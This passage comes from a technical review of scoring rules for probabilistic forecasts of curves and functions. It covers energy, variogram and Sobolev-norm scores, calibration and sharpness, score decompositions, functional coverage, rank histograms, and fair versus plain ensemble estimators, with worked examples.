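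These experiments used only two variables, normal distributions and very large ensembles. In *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) based their simulations on historical commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates, and included models that differed in pointwise distributions, dependence and calibration windows. They compared the energy score with three variogram scores by mean relative score, error rate and a generalised discrimination heuristic. The variogram score with p = 0.5 did best overall.

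The mean relative score has the weakness that Ziel and Berk identified, but it was only one of three measures. Ziel and Berk also used p = 1 in their variogram score, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. The energy score can detect wrong dependence given enough outcomes and draws, but in realistic applications a well-chosen variogram score may detect it with fewer.

### Smaller exponents and other kernels

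One remedy that keeps the score strictly proper is to lower the exponent β. Stock (2022), in *Investigations on the discrimination ability of multivariate scoring rules*, compared exponents in simulations with normal distributions and with a Gumbel copula, under which large values tend to occur together. In Diebold–Mariano tests, the energy score usually discriminated better with a smaller β.

One possible reason is that, in the approximation for functions with many modes, the penalty for wrong dependence divided by the noise from sampling functions is proportional to 1 − β/2. Lowering β from 1 towards 0 can therefore at most double this ratio. A smaller β also doesn't help in every case. When forecast A is correct and the scores are computed exactly, the average difference between the scores of A and B is 4.6 times its standard deviation at β = 1, but only 3.5 times at β = 0.5.

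Stock also introduced a new score from the limit as β tends to 0. Since t^β ≈ 1 + β log t for small β, subtracting ½ from the energy score and dividing by β gives, in the limit,

E log‖X − y‖ − ½E log‖X − X′‖.

Stock shows that this score is strictly proper for a broad class of multivariate distributions. The score is unsuitable for a forecast that consists of a finite collection of curves, such as the forests of Kundu and Linero, because two draws are sometimes the same curve. The distance between them is then zero, and its logarithm makes the spread term infinite.

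Kernel scores let the evaluator choose a kernel as well as a norm. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖f − g‖²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ sets which distances count as large. If ℓ is far below the typical distance between functions, the kernel is close to zero for almost every pair, and all forecasts get nearly the same score. If ℓ is far above it, the score approaches a multiple of the squared error of the mean function and depends little on the rest of the distribution.

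Even with a moderate ℓ, the kernel score is not necessarily better than the energy score. With ℓ = 1, forecasting B when A is true raises the expected kernel score by 21%, compared with 15% for the energy score. But the difference between the two forecasts' kernel scores varies much more between outcomes than the difference between their energy scores, with a mean of 0.044 and a standard deviation of 0.037.

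Allen and colleagues point out that the variogram score is also a kernel score. Its kernel compares the differences |yᵢ − yⱼ|^p within each function instead of the functions themselves. This suggests first choosing which features to compare, then choosing the distance between them.

### Norms that include derivatives

For smooth functions, the derivative is a natural feature to add. Let Dy be the derivative of y, and replace the squared L2 distance in the energy score with

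a‖f − g‖² + b‖Df − Dg‖²,

where a and b are positive weights. This is a squared *Sobolev* distance. The resulting score is strictly proper if the expected norms are finite, because the pair (y, Dy) is in a Hilbert space and different functions give different pairs.

Many errors in dependence appear as errors in the pointwise variance of the derivative, which the energy score detects more easily. For example, if y is a Gaussian process with variance 1 and correlation exp(−(s − t)²/(2ℓ²)), the length scale ℓ does not affect the distribution of y at any single point, but the derivative has standard deviation 1/ℓ. As ℓ falls from 0.34 to 0.07 in Kundu and Linero's roughness simulation, this standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 14. Under the L2 norm, predicting with one of these two length scales when the other is true raises the expected score by only about 3 or 4%.

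#### The functional random forest study

Kundu and Linero compared forecasting methods under both norms. They drew five covariates for each simulated person and combined them into one number, η, which controlled the distribution of that person's curve. There were 100 grid points per curve and 20 simulated datasets for each of five settings:

- **Changing spread.** The mean is a sine wave, and the standard deviation around it grows with η.
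- **Changing mean.** The mean has a bump in the middle of the domain, and its height grows with η.
- **Mixture.** Each curve comes from either a smooth process or a rough one with a different mean, and η sets the probabilities.
- **Warping.** A bump is randomly stretched and shifted in time, more strongly for larger η.
- **Roughness.** Only the length scale depends on η.

Kundu and Linero tested three versions of their forest, which split the data using a Sobolev kernel, an L2 kernel or a kernel based on principal components. They also tested nearest neighbours, which forecasts the observed curves of the people with the most similar covariates, and a functional linear model, which predicts a mean curve and adds a residual curve from a randomly chosen person in the training data. They scored all five methods with the energy score, using 10 sampled curves per forecast in their illustrations,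 and with a Gaussian kernel score.

| Setting | Energy score with the Sobolev norm | Energy score with the L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Changing spread | Sobolev forest ranks first | Forests still among the best, mostly by less |
| Changing mean | Sobolev forest ranks first | Linear model ranks first |
| Mixture | Sobolev forest ranks first | Forests still among the best, mostly by less |
| Warping | Another method ranks first | Forests still among the best, mostly by less |
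| Roughness | Sobolev forest ranks first, with a strong advantage | Linear model ranks first, but no clear differences |

The roughness setting gives the clearest evidence for including the derivative in the norm. The linear model draws residuals from everyone, so it predicts the same mixture of smooth and rough curves for each person. That prediction is plainly wrong, yet the model had the best average rank of the five methods under the L2 norm. In a typical dataset, none of the pairwise differences under this norm was significant at the 5% level. Kundu and Linero reasonably interpret this as the L2 score failing to distinguish the methods.

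The reversal in the changing-mean setting is harder to interpret. In that setting, the variation around the mean is the same for everyone, so drawing residuals from other people is appropriate, and the linear model can approximate the mean well. Both versions of the score are strictly proper, but neither forecast is exactly right, so the ranking depends on whether errors in level or slope matter more. Kundu and Linero's general preference for Sobolev scores seems justified when roughness matters, but less so when users mainly care about the level of the curve.

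They also tested the methods on activity curves from 4,099 people in a US health survey, with 20 random splits into training and test data. The forest's energy score was lower than the linear model's in all 20 splits, by 0.013 on average, and lower than that of nearest neighbours in 19, by 0.010.

#### The price of a derivative

Adding a derivative to the norm reduces the influence of the function's level, because a constant bias does not affect the derivative. If there are many modes of variation, and the weights make y and Dy contribute equally to the squared distance, the relative penalty for a small constant bias is half that under the L2 norm.

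The weights must also account for the different units of y and Dy, such as °C and °C per hour. Kundu and Linero scale the two parts so that they are about equally large in the data. For a fair comparison, an evaluator should fix these scales before seeing the test outcomes. The outcome must have a derivative, which rules out B because it has jumps. On a fine grid, measurement noise can dominate the derivative.

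Kundu and Linero suggest replacing y in the forest's kernel with the pair (y, y²) to detect changes in spread, or with its principal components when the curves are noisy. Either transformation could also be used in the energy score, but the score is no longer strictly proper if only finitely many principal components are kept, because functions that differ only in the discarded components become identical.

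### Probability away from the outcome

All these scores depend on where the forecast puts its probability, even far from the outcome. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, considers this a serious flaw. A score is *local* if it depends only on the probability density at the outcome. For continuous variables, the logarithmic score is essentially the only smooth proper score that is local.

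Du's main example compares two forecasts with the same two-humped shape but different centres. In a simple version, the first spreads its probability evenly over −1.5 to −0.5 and 0.5 to 1.5. The second is the same forecast shifted up by 1, so it covers −0.5 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 2.5. If the outcome is 0, the density there is zero under the first forecast and 0.5 under the second. Yet the first scores better, with a CRPS of 0.417 against 0.542 for the second.

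This is because the CRPS of a fixed forecast is lowest when the outcome is at the forecast's median, even if there is no probability nearby. Du shows that the energy score family has the same property. One forecast can score worse than another no matter how many times more density it gives to the outcome.

Du also objects that rankings can change when the variable is transformed. In an example with wind speed and wind power, which is proportional to the cube of the speed, the CRPS gives a better score to one forecast for speeds below 11.5 and to the other for speeds above it. When the forecasts are converted to power, the switch occurs at a power equivalent to a speed of 11.9. Between those speeds, the ranking depends on whether speed or power is scored. The ranking under the logarithmic score does not change, because a smooth one-to-one transformation changes both forecasts' scores by the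 same amount. Du therefore recommends always reporting the logarithmic score.

A common reply is that users often care about nearness, as in the earlier example of hospital beds. But, as Du points out, the CRPS does not always reward probability close to the outcome. In the two-humped example, the second forecast put half its probability within 0.5 of the outcome, and the first put none. But the second also put half its probability about 2 away, so its average distance from the outcome was greater, 1.125 against 1. Someone whose losses grow in proportion to the error could reasonably prefer the first forecast, whereas someone who gains only from a near-exact prediction would not.

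The case against non-local scores is weaker for functions because the logarithmic score is often undefined. An ensemble of curves almost never contains the exact outcome, so nearly all ensembles would get an equally bad score if it depended only on the probability of that outcome. Comparing ensembles therefore requires some notion of distance between curves.

The norm determines how near a prediction is to the outcome, and the L2 norm can measure this poorly. Suppose a ten-minute shower brings 10 mm of rain. One forecaster predicts the same shower an hour too early, and another predicts it six hours too early. Neither predicted shower overlaps with the real one, so both predicted rainfall curves are at the same L2 distance from the outcome. If we instead compare the total rainfall since midnight, the distances over the day are about 2 mm and 5 mm, so the energy score of the running total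 favors the forecaster who was only an hour off. This score is still strictly proper, because different rainfall curves have different running totals.

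## How the two scores weigh calibration against sharpness

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) sets out the principle that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration, and illustrates it with four imaginary forecasters. The principle has two requirements, which a score must combine into a single number.

In the simulation, each day has a state μ drawn from N(0, 1), and the day's outcome is drawn from N(μ, 1). The ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts N(μ, 1). The climatological forecaster forecasts N(0, 2) every day, which is the long-run distribution of the outcomes. The unfocused forecaster forecasts an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random. Hamill's forecaster starts from N(μ, 1) and, at random, raises the mean by ½, lowers the mean by ½, or increases the standard deviation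 by 30%.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Average CRPS | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 4.13 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 5.83 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 4.58 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 4.61 |

The coverage and CRPS come from 10,000 simulated days, and the interval scores are calculated from the set-up. Coverage and the usual check of calibration, the *probability integral transform* (PIT), hardly distinguish the four forecasters. The PIT is the forecast's distribution function evaluated at the outcome, and its values are uniform between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are right. All four forecasters have nearly flat PIT histograms.

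The climatological forecaster is calibrated but not sharp. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes the gap between such a forecaster and an ideal one purely to the information each uses. Both scores rank the ideal forecaster first and the climatological one last. Of the other two, the CRPS slightly favours Hamill's forecaster, while the interval score slightly favours the unfocused one.

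Choosing the sharpest forecaster among those with flat PIT histograms can pick the wrong one. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration leads to the ideal forecast if the notion of calibration is strong enough, but they show that a flat PIT histogram is too weak. In one version of their counterexample, temperature has mean 0 °C every day, with a standard deviation of 1 °C on odd days and 0.25 °C on even days. A forecaster predicts an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(0, 0.5²) on odd days, and the same shape at half the width on even days. The PIT values are exactly uniform when the two kinds of day are pooled, yet the average variance of the forecasts is 0.39, below the true average of 0.53.

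The CRPS still favours the true distributions, with a score of 0.353 against 0.361, because propriety applies to each day separately. A forecaster who states the same distribution every day cannot exploit the PIT in this way. Gneiting and colleagues prove that if such a forecast has uniform PIT values, its variance is at least the average true variance. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) also proves a weak form of the conjecture.

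### The expected score when the spread is wrong

To see how the interval score balances width against misses, suppose the truth is N(0, 1) and the forecaster states N(0, σ²), so the 90% interval is ±zσ with z = 1.645. Let φ and Φ be the density and distribution function of N(0, 1). The average amount by which the outcome exceeds an upper bound u, counting zero when it does not, is

∫_u^∞ (y − u)φ(y) dy = φ(u) − u(1 − Φ(u)).

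Each side has a penalty factor of 20, so the expected score is

2zσ + 40[φ(zσ) − zσ(1 − Φ(zσ))].

| Stated σ | Coverage | Width | Penalty below | Penalty above | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.9% | 1.64 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 6.27 |
| 1 (the truth) | 90% | 3.29 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 6.58 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 6.58 |

Even the correct forecast incurs some penalties, so they do not measure miscalibration. The imbalance between the penalties below and above the interval is more informative. For example, a forecaster who states N(0.5, 1) has an expected penalty of 1.25 below the interval and 0.11 above it, which indicates that the forecasts are too high.

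The expected CRPS of the same forecasts is 0.61 at σ = 0.5, 0.56 at σ = 1 and 0.66 at σ = 2. This expected CRPS equals the energy score derived earlier for function A, the flat line at a random height, when the forecaster misstates the spread of the height.

The relative increase is the same for any Gaussian random function Y with mean function m. If a forecaster has the right mean and correlations but multiplies every standard deviation by σ, the difference between a forecast draw and the outcome has the same distribution as √(1 + σ²)(Y − m). The difference between two forecast draws has the same distribution as √2 σ(Y − m). The expected energy score is therefore

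E‖Y − m‖ (√(1 + σ²) − σ/√2).

The norm and the dependence between cells affect only the first factor, so doubling the spread raises the expected score by 16% for function A and also for function B, whose cells are independent.

A small relative error ε in the spread raises the expected 90% interval score by about 1.35ε² times its minimum, but the expected CRPS by only about 0.25ε² times its minimum. The interval score is also noisier, however. The next table gives the number of independent outcomes needed for the expected score difference between the incorrect and correct forecasts to reach twice its standard error.

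| Stated σ | Increase, interval score | Increase, CRPS | Outcomes needed, interval score | Outcomes needed, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 8% | 30 | 32 |
| 1.1 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 60% | 16% | 8 | 11 |

The interval score is about five times as steep as the CRPS, but it needs more outcomes to detect a 10% error. Its evidence comes mainly from the one outcome in ten that falls outside the interval, whereas every outcome affects the CRPS difference. With 99% intervals the curve is even steeper, yet detecting the error would take more than 2,500 outcomes. The steepness of a score is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects wrong spread.

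The scores also penalize large errors in the spread differently. A forecaster who states the mean with complete certainty has an expected interval score of 15.96, nearly four times the minimum. A forecaster would have to overstate the spread by a factor of 4.9 to score as badly. Under the CRPS, the expected score for complete certainty is only 41% higher than for the correct forecast, and overstating the spread by a factor of 2.8 is just as bad. If false confidence is especially dangerous, this is a reason to report the interval score at a high level alongside the energy score.

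### What the two terms of the energy score measure

The values for function A show that the distance term of the energy score, E‖X − y‖, and its spread term, ½E‖X − X′‖, do not measure calibration and sharpness respectively.

| Stated σ | Expected distance term | Spread term | Expected energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.892 | 0.282 | 0.610 |
| 1 (the truth) | 1.128 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 1.784 | 1.128 | 0.656 |

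The distance term in the energy score is lowest for the overconfident forecast, so it cannot measure miscalibration. The spread term depends only on the forecast, as sharpness does, but the score subtracts it, so on its own this term gives vaguer forecasts better scores.

A forecast is calibrated in the strongest sense, called *auto-calibration*, if, across all the occasions on which the forecaster issues a distribution P, the outcomes have distribution P. The outcome then behaves like another draw from the forecast, so the expected distance term is twice the spread term, and the expected score equals the spread term.

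Among auto-calibrated forecasts, the sharpest one, meaning the one with the smallest average distance between draws, has the lowest energy score. The expected score is 0.564 for the ideal forecaster and 0.798 for the climatological forecaster, slightly above the 0.78 in the simulation. Gneiting and Raftery call the best attainable expected score under a given truth its *generalised entropy*.

A distance term twice as large as the spread term does not prove calibration. The unfocused forecaster has an expected distance term of 1.264, exactly twice its spread term of 0.632, yet almost every forecast is wrong.

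*Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) mentions another measure of the sharpness of a joint forecast, the determinant of the predictive covariance matrix. This measure suits a few variables better than a function on a grid. With two or more cells, the determinant is 0 for A and 1 for B, so A looks perfectly sharp even though it is as uncertain as B in every cell. The spread terms, 0.564 for A and about 0.707 for B, give a more reasonable comparison.

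### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A mean score can be separated into parts that do correspond to calibration and informativeness. For each forecast P, let Q_P be the distribution of outcomes on the occasions when the forecaster issued P, and let Q be the distribution of all outcomes together. Replacing every P with Q_P lowers the expected energy score by ½E D²(P, Q_P), where D² is the squared energy distance. Replacing every Q_P with Q then raises it by ½E D²(Q_P, Q), and the result is the score of a climatological forecast. Hence

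mean score = ½E D²(P, Q_P) − ½E D²(Q_P, Q) + ½E‖Y − Y′‖,

where Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. The three parts are called *miscalibration*, *discrimination* and *uncertainty*. Lower miscalibration is better, and so is higher discrimination, which measures how much the outcomes differ between forecasts. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. The ideal forecaster's score is 0 − 0.234 + 0.798, and the climatological forecaster's is 0 − 0 + 0.798.

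Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, trace the idea to Murphy's 1973 work on yes-or-no forecasts and give an example for the CRPS from Candille and Talagrand. A forecaster predicts a uniform distribution on (−1, 0) on half the days and on (0, 1) on the other half. The outcome y always falls in the predicted interval, but it is more likely to be near the end farther from zero. Its density is 2y on the days with a forecast of (0, 1) and −2y on the other days.

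| Forecast | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|
| As issued | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| After perfect recalibration | 2/15 = 0.133 |
| Distribution of all outcomes, every day | 2/5 = 0.400 |

Miscalibration is 0.167 − 0.133 = 0.033, and discrimination is 0.400 − 0.133 = 0.267, so the forecast is very informative and slightly miscalibrated. A PIT histogram would not show the miscalibration, because the outcomes are too high on half the days and too low on the other half, and the errors cancel. The 90% intervals also cover exactly 90% of outcomes.

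This works because the forecaster issues only two different forecasts, each many times. In practice, nearly every forecast is unique and has only one outcome. The "recalibrated" forecast then puts all its probability on that outcome and scores 0, so the whole mean score counts as miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues find this for ensemble forecasts of daily rainfall at Frankfurt airport, where the mean CRPS and the miscalibration are both 0.75 mm.

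Their solution preserves the order of the forecasts. If one forecast gives a higher probability than another of exceeding every threshold, its recalibrated version must give probabilities at least as high as the other's. Subject to this constraint, they choose the recalibrated distributions with the lowest mean CRPS. For Frankfurt, this gives a miscalibration of 0.34, a discrimination of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 1.21. Decomposing the score separately at each threshold gives a miscalibration of only 0.16, and decomposing it at each quantile level gives 0.18. The mean score is the same in every case, but the amount attributed to miscalibration depends heavily on the method.

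The decomposition can still explain why scores differ. In tests at four European airports, Arnold and colleagues found that scores worsened as the lead time grew from one to five days because discrimination fell. The raw ensembles discriminated very well but were poorly calibrated, and statistical correction improved their scores considerably.

The order-based method does not work for functions because curves have no natural order. An evaluator could decompose the CRPS at each point and integrate the parts, but this would ignore the dependence between points. Grouping similar forecasts preserves this dependence, but the result varies with the choice of groups.

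As noted earlier, the energy score can be written as an average of CRPS values for random weighted sums of the function's coefficients. The evaluator could therefore also apply the order-based decomposition to each weighted sum and average the parts. The averaged parts would be non-negative and add up exactly to the energy score, but they would assess each weighted sum separately instead of the joint distribution. This approach would also need enough forecasts that can be ordered. Two normal distributions with different standard deviations cannot be ordered, because each gives a higher probability than the other of exceeding some thresholds.

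### Coverage of a function

Since decompositions are difficult for functions, evaluators usually report coverage beside the score. For a band and a set of test functions, coverage can mean several things:

- *Average pointwise coverage* is the share of all points, over all test functions, at which the function is inside the band.
- *Domain coverage* is the share of the domain on which one particular function is inside the band.
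- *Functional coverage* is the share of test functions that stay inside the band everywhere.

Franco-Villoria and Ignaccolo (2017), in *Bootstrap based uncertainty bands for prediction in functional kriging*, use the last two names. Ma, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2024), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification for Operator Learning via Conformal Prediction*, use an intermediate measure, the share of test functions whose domain coverage reaches a chosen threshold. They also report the average width.

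Functions A and B, which share the pointwise 90% band ±1.645, show how far these measures can diverge.

| Measure | A | B with 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Average pointwise coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Functions with at least 85% of the domain covered | 90% | 96% |
| Functions with at least 90% of the domain covered | 90% | 58% |
| Functional coverage | 90% | 0.003% |

The band has the correct quantiles in both cases, so low functional coverage does not mean that the pointwise intervals are wrong. Low coverage of this kind would be a fault only in a simultaneous band. If the forecaster issues sampled functions, the evaluator can compare the functional coverage of those samples with the observed coverage. A forecaster who predicts A when B is true expects 90% of functions to stay inside the band, but almost none do.

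Functional coverage also depends on the grid, because every extra point is another chance for the function to leave the band. Franco-Villoria and Ignaccolo predicted curves at unmonitored places from curves measured elsewhere. Because they used 101 points per curve, they counted a curve as covered if at least 95% of it, or 90% in a looser version, was inside the band. In one of their harder simulations, the median domain coverage of a 95% band was 90.1% at one site. The 5th percentile was 84.2%, so functional coverage could not reach 95% there even in the looser version. With real data they had only one curve per site, so they could report domain coverage but not functional coverage. Domain coverage was between 98.9% and 100% for daily temperatures at five Canadian stations.

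A set of functions can also be a ball instead of a band. *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators* (Millard, Lindemann and Baheri, 2025) constructs a ball of all functions within a certain L2 distance of the prediction, with the radius chosen so that the ball contains the true function with at least a stated probability. This covers the function as a whole but gives little information about any particular point. For a temperature curve, a ball of radius 1 °C includes curves that are 10 °C from the prediction for 1% of the day (about 14 minutes). Millard and colleagues also point out that a good CRPS does not guarantee coverage for any single forecast.

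Average coverage can be correct even when a band is poor almost everywhere. On the earlier map, where the standard deviation is 1 °C over the sea and 5 °C over land, a band of ±6.41 °C everywhere covers practically 100% of the values over the sea and 80% over land, for an average of 90%. Its expected integrated interval score is 17.5, compared with 12.4 for the correct band, which has the same average coverage. Mapping the coverage would reveal the problem, as would plotting it against the stated width.

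A method's intervals can also have accurate coverage at one level and inaccurate coverage at another. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of predicting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the north-western United States. The 90% intervals from a standard time-series model covered 90.4% of 5,136 outcomes, the closest of the three, but its 50% intervals covered 55.6%. Researchers who use conformal methods often call a forecast calibrated when its intervals have guaranteed coverage. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that such a guarantee is not directly linked to PIT calibration.

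### Rank histograms for curves

A *rank histogram* is the equivalent of a PIT histogram for an ensemble of numbers. The evaluator finds the position of each outcome among the M ensemble members and counts how often each of the M + 1 ranks occurs. If the outcome behaves like another member, all the ranks are equally likely. A U shape often means the ensemble is too narrow, a hump means it is too wide, and a slope suggests bias.

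Curves have no unique ordering, as *Forecasting* (2020) notes, so to rank them an evaluator first turns each curve into a number with a *pre-rank function*. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) points out that this works for any kind of outcome. For example, the evaluator might use each curve's maximum and rank the observed maximum among the maxima of the sampled curves.

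*Assessing the calibration of high-dimensional ensemble forecasts using rank histograms* (2013) examines two general-purpose ways to rank curves. The *average rank* of a curve is the mean of its ranks at each grid point. Its *band depth* measures how central it is, and the most central curves get the highest ranks. A common version of band depth takes the share of the domain on which the curve lies between two other curves, averaged over all pairs.

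With many cells and a large ensemble, we can work out both histograms for A and B.

| Truth | Ensemble | Average-rank histogram | Band-depth histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Outcome lowest or highest, half the time each | Outcome highest 58% of the time, lowest 42% |
| B | A | Outcome always near the middle | Outcome always about 42% of the way up |

The 58% follows from the band depths. An outcome from A at a given height has probability level p = Φ(height). In any cell, two independent draws from the ensemble lie on opposite sides of the outcome with probability 2p(1 − p), which is its band depth. The members of ensemble B pass through all levels, so their depths are close to the average of 2p(1 − p) over all levels, which is 1/3. The outcome is deeper than all of them if p is between 0.211 and 0.789, which has probability 58%.

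The average-rank histogram for truth A and ensemble B is U-shaped because, although the ensemble's spread is correct in every cell, its distribution of the domain average is too narrow. In the band-depth histogram, a U shape indicates too little correlation in the ensemble, a hump indicates too much correlation, and too many high ranks indicate too much spread. Too many low ranks can indicate either bias or too little spread, so it helps to look at both histograms. *Enhancing multivariate post-processed visibility predictions utilizing CAMS forecasts* (2024) adds a rank histogram that uses the energy score as the pre-rank function, so outcomes unlike the ensemble members get high ranks.

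A flat histogram shows calibration only for the chosen feature of the curve. If the climate is stable, an ensemble of curves picked at random from the historical record gives a flat histogram for every pre-rank function, even though it uses no information about the day being forecast. A sharper calibrated forecast would still get a better energy score. Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins generally adequate for a PIT histogram. They caution that dependence between outcomes often makes formal tests of flatness difficult, especially when an evaluator pools values from different places.

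## Approximation from a finite number of samples

The energy score contains two expectations, and the interval score uses two quantiles at each point. When the forecast is an ensemble of M sampled functions, the evaluator must estimate all of these from the samples. This adds noise and can also bias the scores, because a small ensemble often scores worse on average than the distribution it came from. In this section the grid is fixed, so each function is a list of values, and its squared norm is a weighted sum of the squared values.

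### Two estimators of the energy score

Let x₁, …, x_M be the sampled functions and y the outcome. The two common estimators differ only in how they average the distances between samples:

ES_plain = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,
ES_fair = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (1/(2M(M−1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

The double sum has M² terms, but M of them compare a sample with itself and are zero. If the samples are independent draws from P, each of the other M(M−1) terms has expectation E‖X − X′‖. Dividing by 2M(M−1) therefore gives the correct spread term on average, whereas dividing by 2M² makes it too small by a factor of 1 − 1/M. It follows that

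E[ES_plain] = ES(P, y) + E‖X − X′‖/(2M) and E[ES_fair] = ES(P, y).

Ferro et al. (2008) derived this correction for the CRPS, and scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts* shows that it extends to every kernel score built from a distance.

This worked example uses a grid with two times of day, each with weight ½, and an ensemble of three temperature forecasts in °C.

| | Morning | Afternoon | Distance to outcome |
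|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 12 | 18 | |
| x₁ | 15 | 21 | 3 |
| x₂ | 9 | 15 | 3 |
| x₃ | 16 | 14 | 4 |

The average distance to the outcome is 10/3 = 3.33. The distance between x₁ and x₂ is 6, and x₃ is at distance 5 from each of them, so the double sum is 2 × (6 + 5 + 5) = 32. The plain score is 3.33 − 32/18 = 1.56, and the fair score is 3.33 − 32/12 = 0.67. With only three samples, changing the divisor from 18 to 12 more than halves the score.

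### Scoring the ensemble or the distribution behind it

The plain formula is the exact energy score of a forecast that gives each sampled function probability 1/M. This is the right score for someone who receives ten temperature maps and treats each as having a 10% chance. The scoringrules package uses it by default, on the grounds that people generally have to make decisions from the samples they have. The fair formula estimates the score of the distribution that produced the samples, which is usually what matters when comparing forecasting methods.

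The forests of Kundu and Linero show the difference. Their forecast is itself a discrete distribution, with weight wᵢ on each observed curve Yᵢ, so its exact energy score is

Σᵢ wᵢ‖Yᵢ − y‖ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ‖Yᵢ − Yⱼ‖,

with no correction. But if the evaluator draws ten curves from the forest to save time, those ten curves are only a sample of the forecast, and the fair formula applies.

If the forecast is the true distribution, the plain score is on average 1 + 1/M times the true score, so it is 10% too high with 10 samples and 1% too high with 100. This bias can reverse a comparison between ensembles of different sizes. Suppose the outcome is function A, the flat line at a random height. A forecaster who issues 5 draws from A has an expected plain score of 0.677. A forecaster who issues 100 draws from function B, which has independent cells, appears better with an expected plain score of 0.654,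 even though this forecast has the wrong dependence.

*Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) reports plain energy scores that keep improving up to 256 samples, and notes that some improvement is expected from the larger ensemble alone. For a calibrated forecast, going from 10 samples to 256 lowers the expected plain score by 9% even though the underlying distribution is unchanged. The paper keeps the plain formula on the grounds that no multivariate fair score had been proposed, but the energy score can be corrected in the same way as the CRPS. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) uses fair estimators to compare ensembles of different sizes.

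Evaluators can also estimate how a forecast would score with a different number of samples. *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024) describes how to adjust a score from an ensemble of n members to one of m members, with the fair score as the limit when m goes to infinity. For the energy score, the evaluator divides the mean distance between different samples by 2m and adds the result to the fair score. In the three-sample example, the fair score is 0.67 and the mean distance is 16/3, so the estimated plain score of a 50-member ensemble from the same source is 0.67 + 0.05 = 0.72.

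### Why the plain score favours too little spread

Even if all ensembles have the same size, the plain score can favour the wrong forecaster. Its spread term gives too little credit for spread, as if the factor ½ in the energy score were ½(1 − 1/M). For a Gaussian random function with the right mean and correlations, the standard deviation that minimises the expected plain score is σ times the true one, where

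σ²/(1 + σ²) = ½(1 − 1/M)².

| Ensemble size | Best spread under the plain score, as a share of the true spread |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* gives the values for the CRPS of a single normally distributed number with 2, 4 and 8 ensemble members. The same values apply to Gaussian functions because the norm and the correlations only multiply the whole expected score by a constant.

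Ferro calls a score *fair* if its expected value over both the random ensemble and the outcome is lowest when the members are drawn from the outcome's own distribution. This definition assumes that the forecaster issues a random sample. No score can make random sampling the best strategy for a forecaster who is free to choose each member, because the expected score depends only on the chosen values, and the forecaster could work out the best ones and issue those.

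For single numbers and the plain CRPS, Ferro cites Bröcker's result that the best M values are the quantiles at levels (i − ½)/M. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares a 200-member ensemble with a 10-member one. It cannot use the fair CRPS because the 200 members are not exchangeable, so it reduces them to 10 of their quantiles. This favours the reduced ensemble, because ten well-placed quantiles score better than ten random draws. If the truth is N(0, 1) and both forecasts have exactly this distribution, the expected plain CRPS is 0.568 for the ten exact quantiles and 0.621 for ten draws, an advantage of about 8% even with no difference in skill.

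The bias can also reward too much spread rather than overconfidence. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) finds this for the uncorrected logarithmic score of a normal distribution fitted to the members.

In some comparisons the correction hardly matters. Ferro scored seasonal rainfall forecasts from two weather centres, and the correction lowered the CRPS from 51 to 49 mm per month for one and from 42 to 39 for the other. The ranking stayed the same, and the standard errors, 8.8 and 6.5, were much larger than the corrections.

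### What can go wrong with the fair score

The fair score is correct on average, but individual values can be strange. It is an average, over all pairs of different samples, of

½(‖xᵢ − y‖ + ‖xⱼ − y‖ − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖).

*DLESyM-Ocean* (2026), which describes a machine-learned model of the upper ocean and sea ice, points out that the two-member fair CRPS is zero whenever the outcome lies between the members, however far apart they are. If the outcome is outside them, the score is its distance to the nearer member. When the members and the outcome are all drawn from N(0, 1), the outcome lies between the members a third of the time. The score averages 0.846 the rest of the time, so its overall mean is the correct 0.564.

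If two curves lie on opposite sides of the outcome at every point, their integrated fair CRPS is zero. The fair energy score with the L2 norm is zero only if the outcome is a weighted average of the two curves, with the same weights at every point.

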